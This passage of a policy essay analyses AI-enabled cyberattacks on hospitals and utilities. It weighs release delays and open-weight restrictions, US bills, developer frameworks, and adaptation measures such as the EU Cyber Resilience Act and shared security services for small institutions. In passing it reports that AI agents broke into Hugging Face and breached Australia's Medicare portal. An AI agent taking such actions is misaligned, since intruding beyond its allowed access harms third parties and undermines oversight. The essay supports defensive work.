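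It is too late to restrict access to AI with the hacking skills of mid-2026, because the weights are public. Lasting restrictions could still work for stronger models, but only if Chinese laboratories and every other capable developer kept theirs closed too. Toner supports limited delays and doesn't oppose the three measures as such, but objects to making indefinite prevention the goal.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, resist controls more strongly. They accept voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders more time, and consider export controls on chips a modest step, but they oppose licences for models and bans on open weights. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking.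 They argue that enforcing a ban on dangerous abilities would take an increasing number of extraordinary measures, and that its advocates should say in advance where they would stop.

They also appeal to history. Automated tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, have for years been far better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone could download them, and defenders gained more than attackers did. The US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, then gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

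The comparison with fuzzers is weak because a skilled person still has to turn the crash a fuzzer finds into an attack and carry it out. AI agents can do the whole job, so they remove the shortage of skilled attackers that has protected neglected organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids "will be at real risk", and that restricting access might help in the short run.

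They want governments to invest instead in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They admit that this requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of local bodies to act, and that the US government is bad at such work. Their alternative therefore faces the same adaptation lag as the hospitals. This is a serious problem for their position, but it is no argument for relying on restriction alone, because a country that spends the buffer arguing about access will be no better prepared when the weights are released.

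Open models prompted a similar exchange. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, says that tools able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face is also a technology company with many programmers, so its experience is a poor guide to what a hospital could do with the same model.

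### Slowing development

Some people want to slow the development of more capable models, not only their release. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, argues that governments and companies should at least be able to slow down if safety requires it. He worries mainly about humans losing control of superintelligent AI, not about criminals misusing today's models.

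Carlsmith uses a simple model of two countries to show that a race isn't inevitable. In it, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing lowers the risk if your rival is rushing, but if your rival waits, it raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you would do better to wait too. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable once both sides trust it.

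That logic is weaker for hacking. A company that rushes out a model with strong cyber capabilities gains customers, while hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm. The company's own losses from a wave of ransomware may be too small to deter it, whatever its rivals do.

Slowing development at the leading laboratories can also eliminate the buffer before open-weight developers catch up. Suppose the leading laboratories would reach a new hacking ability in month 12 and open-weight developers would reach it in month 17. A six-month slowdown moves the first date to month 18. If the open-weight developers depend on copying the leaders, their date moves to about month 23, and institutions gain six months. If they progress independently, they still get there in month 17, before the leaders, and institutions lose the five months in which only vetted defenders would have had the ability.

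Carlsmith also warns that slowing down could concentrate power over AI or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and that progress could build up during a pause and then suddenly reach a society that hasn't adapted to it. That last risk is greatest for institutions that stop preparing because of a pause.

### What the proposed US laws would do

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, but none had become law. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Two include powers directly relevant to the buffer.

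Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could withhold approval while software makers fixed the flaws the model had found. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials might learn of a dangerous ability months before release. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The liability rule would apply to cases such as an OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal, but not to an attack that a criminal ordered.

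Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If open-weight models trail the most capable models by four to seven months, they could catch up two to four times in that period. At Epoch's rate, the cost of a given ability would fall 47-fold. The law would then have to address newer models than its drafters had in mind.

A US approval rule also can't recall weights that a Chinese company has published. It could stop American companies from selling access to them, but that would inconvenience law-abiding defenders more than criminals. The White House's existing voluntary review doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web.

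### Whether developers count society's readiness

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out what protections they will apply once a model reaches certain levels of ability. These levels mostly describe the model. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, for example, depends on success against well-protected systems. The skill a model needs to qualify as Critical therefore rises when banks and cloud companies improve their defences, but doesn't change when hospitals fall further behind.

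Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Rivals' behaviour can therefore shorten a delay, but the framework has no equivalent rule for lengthening one when hospitals are unprepared.

Companies and governments do sometimes consider whether defenders are ready. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. In June an unnamed US official said that models of that level would have to go through the administration so that the government's national security systems were hardened first, but those systems do not include hospitals or water utilities.

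A framework could account for defenders' readiness by tying each stage of release to a measurable condition. A company might widen access once software makers had shipped fixes for 80% of the serious flaws its model had found, or after six months, whichever came first. The time limit is necessary because maintainers might never reach 80%, and developers of rival open-weight models will not wait for them.

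### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay withholds the model from defenders as well as attackers. Let $H$ be the harm that attackers would do each month with the model, $s$ the share of that harm they could do anyway with other models, and $D$ the harm that excluded defenders could have prevented each month if they had had it. Another month of delay is worthwhile if

$$(1 - s)H > D$$

Suppose that $H$ is 100 and $D$ is 20. While attackers have no substitute, each month of delay reduces net harm by 80. Once other models let attackers do 80% of the harm anyway, delay no longer changes net harm. When a rival publishes an equally capable model, $s$ is 1 and each further month of delay increases net harm by 20.

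The formula leaves out what defenders do during the delay. A five-month delay that saves 80 a month saves 400 in total. If selected defenders use the delay to fix enough flaws to reduce later harm from 100 to 80 a month for two years, that saves another 480. If they do nothing, attackers start five months later.

Delaying wide access therefore makes the most sense when a model has a new ability that attackers can't get elsewhere, and the defenders who have it can fix widely used software quickly. Mythos Preview met the first condition for about four months and the second only in part. Delay makes the least sense when anyone can download an equally capable model. By December, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5, at least on the networks AISI tested. Martin reports that each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42.

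Once criminals can use open-weight models of similar capability, a closed model with working safeguards adds little to what they can do. Refusing a hospital's security supplier access to the closed model then does little to protect anyone, and it stops the supplier from using the model to search its own products for flaws. Developers can keep the most dangerous functions for vetted users and extend vetting beyond large technology companies, starting with the makers of medical devices and grid equipment, whose customers can't fix the flaws themselves.

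## What would help critical institutions adapt sooner?

Restricting AI models gives hospitals and utilities a few extra months, but many of the changes they need take years. They spend some of that time waiting for equipment makers, some waiting for warnings, and some finding staff and money. Different measures shorten each of these delays.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given that the capability exists and who has it. The paper compares this to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

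They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Delaying a model's release affects the second stage. Adaptation affects the last three through avoidance (making dangerous use harder or more costly), defence (making it less likely to succeed) and remedy (limiting the damage after it succeeds). In an attack on a regional hospital, the three could look like this:

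| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A gang sends AI agents against the hospital | Avoidance: arrest gangs, recover ransoms, take unneeded systems off the internet |
| Initial harm | The agents encrypt patient records | Defence: install patches, require a second proof of identity, separate networks |
| Impact | Staff postpone operations and some patients die | Remedy: keep offline backups, practise with paper charts, agree transfers with other hospitals |

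The boundaries depend on what counts as the initial harm. If that harm is the break-in rather than the encryption, catching an intruder who is already inside is a remedy.

The scheme also shows how measures combine. If a hospital faces $N$ serious attempts a year, each succeeds with probability $p$, and each success disrupts care for $L$ days, the expected disruption is

$$N \times p \times L$$

A hospital that faces ten attempted attacks a year, each with a 10% chance of causing 21 days of disruption, can expect 21 days of disruption a year. If AI triples the attempts, the hospital can return to 21 days by halving the success rate and shortening each disruption to 14 days ($30 \times 0.05 \times 14 = 21$). It would have to cut the success rate to 3.3% if it relied on prevention alone. Faster recovery also helps against flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

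Bernardi and colleagues offer the scheme as a way to come up with measures and don't claim to know which are worth the money. They also warn that good ideas can go unused, as when societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking.

### What makers can change

A manufacturer can remove a weakness from all its new products at once. After attackers used default passwords to take over Unitronics water controllers in late 2023, the company took only weeks to release software that removed the default password. Utilities still had to install it on controllers they already owned.

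Changing the programming language can prevent a class of security flaws. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers can use this to run their own commands. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. After Google began writing new Android code in such languages, memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022.

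Google left most of the old code alone, reasoning that its flaws become rarer as people find and fix them. That makes the change manageable, but AI tools that search old code thoroughly can find flaws that people missed. Murphy and Stone cite a proposal to rewrite old code automatically, but even that would leave some flaws. A memory-safe language would probably have reduced the worst flaw in the power-grid library libIEC61850 to a crash, but would not have prevented the worst one in the imaging library DCMTK, which gave access to files outside the intended folder.

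Few makers of industrial equipment have engineers like Google's, and their customers seldom choose a product for its programming language. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) therefore sets minimum security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or network. From December 2027, new products must ship without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. Makers must list at least the main software components and provide security fixes for as long as buyers can expect to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless its useful life is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

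The reporting duties took effect first, on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product has 24 hours from that point to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available.

Reports go to a national response team and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team passes them to its counterparts in other affected countries, though it may delay this for security reasons. The reporting website was running by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

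The duty shortens the time between a maker's discovery of attacks and a public warning, but not the time it takes to build a patch. It would not have helped with the DCMTK and libIEC61850 flaws, because nobody knew of any attacks on them. The Act covers a hospital's routers and a water utility's controllers, but it exempts medical devices such as scanners and infusion pumps, which have their own EU regulations.

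Many companies may not be ready for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law, a larger share than the year before. Before the Act passed, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €29 billion, or 2% of the industry's turnover, and reduce the cost of security incidents by €180–290 billion a year. The Commission proposed the law itself, and nobody can check the savings until products made under the full rules have been in use for some time. Makers will presumably pass part of the cost on to buyers, including hospitals.

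Liability would give makers a reason to do more than the minimum. Under a separate EU directive, software counts as a product, and a maker can be liable if someone is injured because it failed to supply a necessary security update. The directive applies to products first sold after 9 December 2026. An injured patient could claim compensation, but a hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses. Stricter liability might lead makers to abandon old products sooner or stop selling to small customers, so it works best with a required support period.

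### Whether 90 days is still right

Researchers who report a flaw privately often give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish it. Deadlines seem to speed up fixes. Google's Project Zero, which enforces one, found that makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws in 2021, compared with about 80 in 2018.

The risk of waiting is that an attacker finds the same flaw in the meantime. If the chance of someone else finding it within a year is $a$, the chance during an embargo of $T$ days is

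$$1 - (1 - a)^{T/365}$$

Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of zero-days in a year, which works out to 1.4% over 90 days. If AI raised the yearly figure to 50%, the risk of rediscovery over 90 days would be 15.7%, and a 30-day embargo would cut it to 5.5%.

A 30-day deadline for publishing a flaw is reasonable for a browser or cloud service whose maker can update every user automatically. It is too short for software maintained by volunteers. Maintainers had fixed at most about 39% of the flaws in Project Glasswing's early reports after more than five months, so a 30-day deadline would have made hundreds of flaws public before they were fixed. The deadline should depend on how quickly a fix can reach users, with exceptions for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

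Letting makers of industrial and medical equipment start work earlier would be a more useful reform for those products. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced the affected product and the disclosure deadline within a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw itself. A company that builds the affected software into its equipment can then reserve time for testing. The announcement can also help attackers by considerably narrowing their search if it names a small library, though it gives them little help if the program has millions of lines of code.

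Maintainers have less reason to stay silent about a flaw in a library once the fix is public. The interim warnings that Agarwal proposed after finding the DCMTK and libIEC61850 flaws would take maintainers almost no effort, but would mainly help operators who can restrict access to the equipment.

### What buyers can ask for

A hospital's purchase contract can require the vendor to list the software components in each device and, whenever someone publishes a flaw in one of them, to provide a dated statement of whether the device is affected. VEX, a common format for these statements, has four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. The contract might require a statement within five working days and, if the device is affected, a date for the update.

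Contracts that require vendors to list the components in their software can save a lot of time in finding the programs a flaw affects. A US government review board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours responding to a flaw in Log4j, a component in thousands of programs. That is about 16 years of full-time work for one person, although only part of it went to finding the affected programs. A component list has to be accurate to help, and there is little evidence yet on how much such contracts speed up fixes.

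The terms are easy for the buyer to write. The US Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, published model contract language for medical devices in 2022. Getting a supplier to accept the terms is harder for a small hospital, but most American hospitals already buy through purchasing groups, which have far more bargaining power.

New contract terms take effect slowly because they mostly cover new equipment. If a hospital keeps devices for 15 years and replaces an equal share each year, the new terms will cover a third of them after five years. The hospital can cover older devices sooner by adding the terms when it renews maintenance contracts.

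### Why institutions spend too little

An institution that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security. Suppose that a hospital with no security budget has a 20% chance of a serious break-in each year, and that every $100,000 of yearly spending halves it. If a break-in costs $L$ dollars and the hospital spends $x$ hundred thousand dollars, its expected yearly cost is

$$K(x) = 100{,}000x + 0.2 \times 2^{-x} \times L$$

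The cost is lowest at

$$x^* = \log_2\left(\frac{0.2 \times L \times \ln 2}{100{,}000}\right)$$

or at zero if this is negative.

| Who loses money in a break-in | Loss counted | Best yearly spending | Remaining yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | $5 million | $279,000 | 2.9% |
| Hospital, patients and neighbouring hospitals | $20 million | $479,000 | 0.7% |
| Small water utility only | $500,000 | Nothing | 20% |
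| Small water utility and its customers | $5 million | $279,000 | 2.9% |

The water utility spends nothing, even though its customers would lose another $4.5 million. They can't switch suppliers, so it doesn't lose business by leaving them at risk.

Economists' usual answer is to make the institution pay for the harm it causes others. That suits a profitable software company better than a public utility. Residents would pay a fine on their town's water system through their bills, and a town of 1,500 people couldn't raise $279,000 a year for security. Either someone else has to pay for small institutions' security, or many of them have to share the cost.

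### Shared services for small institutions

Targeted warnings are among the cheapest forms of shared help. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings about internet-facing systems with flaws that ransomware gangs exploit, and owners patched, protected or disconnected 852 (49%) of them. Some of those owners would have acted without a warning, and in the other half of cases a warning alone wasn't enough.

DEF CON Franklin matches volunteer security experts with small water utilities. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states in under two years. The volunteers changed default passwords, mapped networks and helped write emergency plans, which almost none of the utilities had. Participants praise the project, but nobody has measured whether it reduced break-ins. It has also reached only a tiny share of about 50,000 water systems, and some utilities dropped out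 to deal with other problems, such as lead pipes.

The project also found that most of what security companies offered utilities for free was useless to them. Jake Braun, the project's founder, called offers that brought further costs "free like a puppy". One free licence required an expensive device, and one free monitoring system needed a paid consultant to interpret its data.

In August 2026 Franklin therefore began paying five security companies to monitor utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. If the monitoring software detects a problem, the utility can ask a volunteer to help fix it. The volunteers matter because some utilities can't act on a warning by themselves. Braun told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade.

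By late November, the resulting Water Watch Center was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That is quick progress for three months, but those systems are only about 0.2% of the ones that qualify.

Accenture, the industrial security firm Dragos and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, are putting $10 million into tools, installation and training for up to 500 utilities, or $20,000 each (Greig, 2026, *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*). At that price, covering the roughly 45,000 small water systems in the United States would cost about $900 million, plus the cost of monitoring after the first year.

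Franklin relies on grants, and Braun says the federal government will eventually have to pay. Congress already funds help for rural water systems through the National Rural Water Association, which runs the new centre, so Congress could increase that funding without a new programme. Hospitals need more money per site. In 2024 the US health department asked for $800 million to help about 2,000 hospitals adopt basic protections, or about $400,000 each, but Congress never approved the money.

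### Replacing old equipment and practising without it

England's health service shows that money and attention can help institutions replace old software. After WannaCry, the government promised £150 million for NHS cyber security over three years, and the NHS agreed a deal with Microsoft for Windows 10. In 2017, about 5% of NHS computers and medical equipment ran Windows XP. By mid-2019, about 2,300 of the NHS's 1.4 million computers did, or 0.16%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the fall because the later count covers only computers, and old software is harder to remove from medical equipment.

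About a million NHS computers were still running Windows 7 within seven months of the end of its ordinary support. A one-off programme can clear such legacy systems, but hospitals will accumulate more if they buy equipment such as scanners without budgeting for later upgrades. Replacement is the most expensive measure, since a single MRI scanner can cost more than a million dollars, so it makes sense to start with machines that staff can neither update nor isolate.

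Hospitals and utilities could hold a first exercise in manual operation within a few months, and it would mostly take staff time. A hospital can print blank charts and medication forms, test whether its backups work, and run a ward on paper for a shift. A water utility can have staff open valves and start pumps by hand. Manual control helped limit the damage in the 2026 attacks on American water utilities. However, running on paper for three weeks is much harder than doing so for a shift, and a utility with two employees can't run several sites by hand for long.

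### The letter of August 2026

More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter on cyber defence on 27 August 2026, according to *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026). OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more common.

The letter asks every organisation to treat security as urgently as a live incident and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses. It asks security companies to make AI tools usable for critical infrastructure and help install them, and governments to fund defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. It asks AI companies to provide access to models, "significant funding", training and practical support. The letter contains no amounts or deadlines, so the signatories endorsed these aims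 without promising anything specific. OpenAI's list of signatories includes many technology companies and banks but no hospital or water utility.

OpenAI itself has made the largest commitment since then. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, promises $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models, training and technical support. Priority groups include water and power utilities, local governments and small banks. The company wants recipients to use the full amount within six months. It also started a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares security information and support among state and local bodies and lost its federal funding in 2025.

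The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the $1bn is mostly credits and services rather than cash, and that nobody can tell how large the discount is without a list price. A rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers", so the training and practical help may be worth more to it than the models. The six months also end at an awkward time, in early March 2027, about when open-weight models may start to match the hacking skills that OpenAI's best models showed in November.

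OpenAI announced the money on the day it released GPT-6 Astra. The timing made it harder to ignore an existing objection that AI developers are asking hospitals, utilities and taxpayers to pay for protection against a danger the developers help create. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI* describes OpenAI as perhaps the company most directly responsible for the change it warns about, citing the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

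Signatories reply that defence is a shared responsibility, as Peterson writes for the security firm Sophos in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The letter also calls for a global response because cyber capabilities are advancing around the world. Many of the weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing patches, existed long before these models.

That reply explains why institutions must strengthen their defences whatever OpenAI does, but it doesn't settle who should pay. Software makers, AI developers and the institutions themselves all contribute to the risk, and a town's water customers have the least control over it. There is a good case for developers paying a regular share into a fund they don't control, which could hire technicians and replace equipment as well as buy AI tools. A voluntary six-month subsidy is quicker to start, but its credits expire in March, so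 a utility can't use them to hire a permanent technician.
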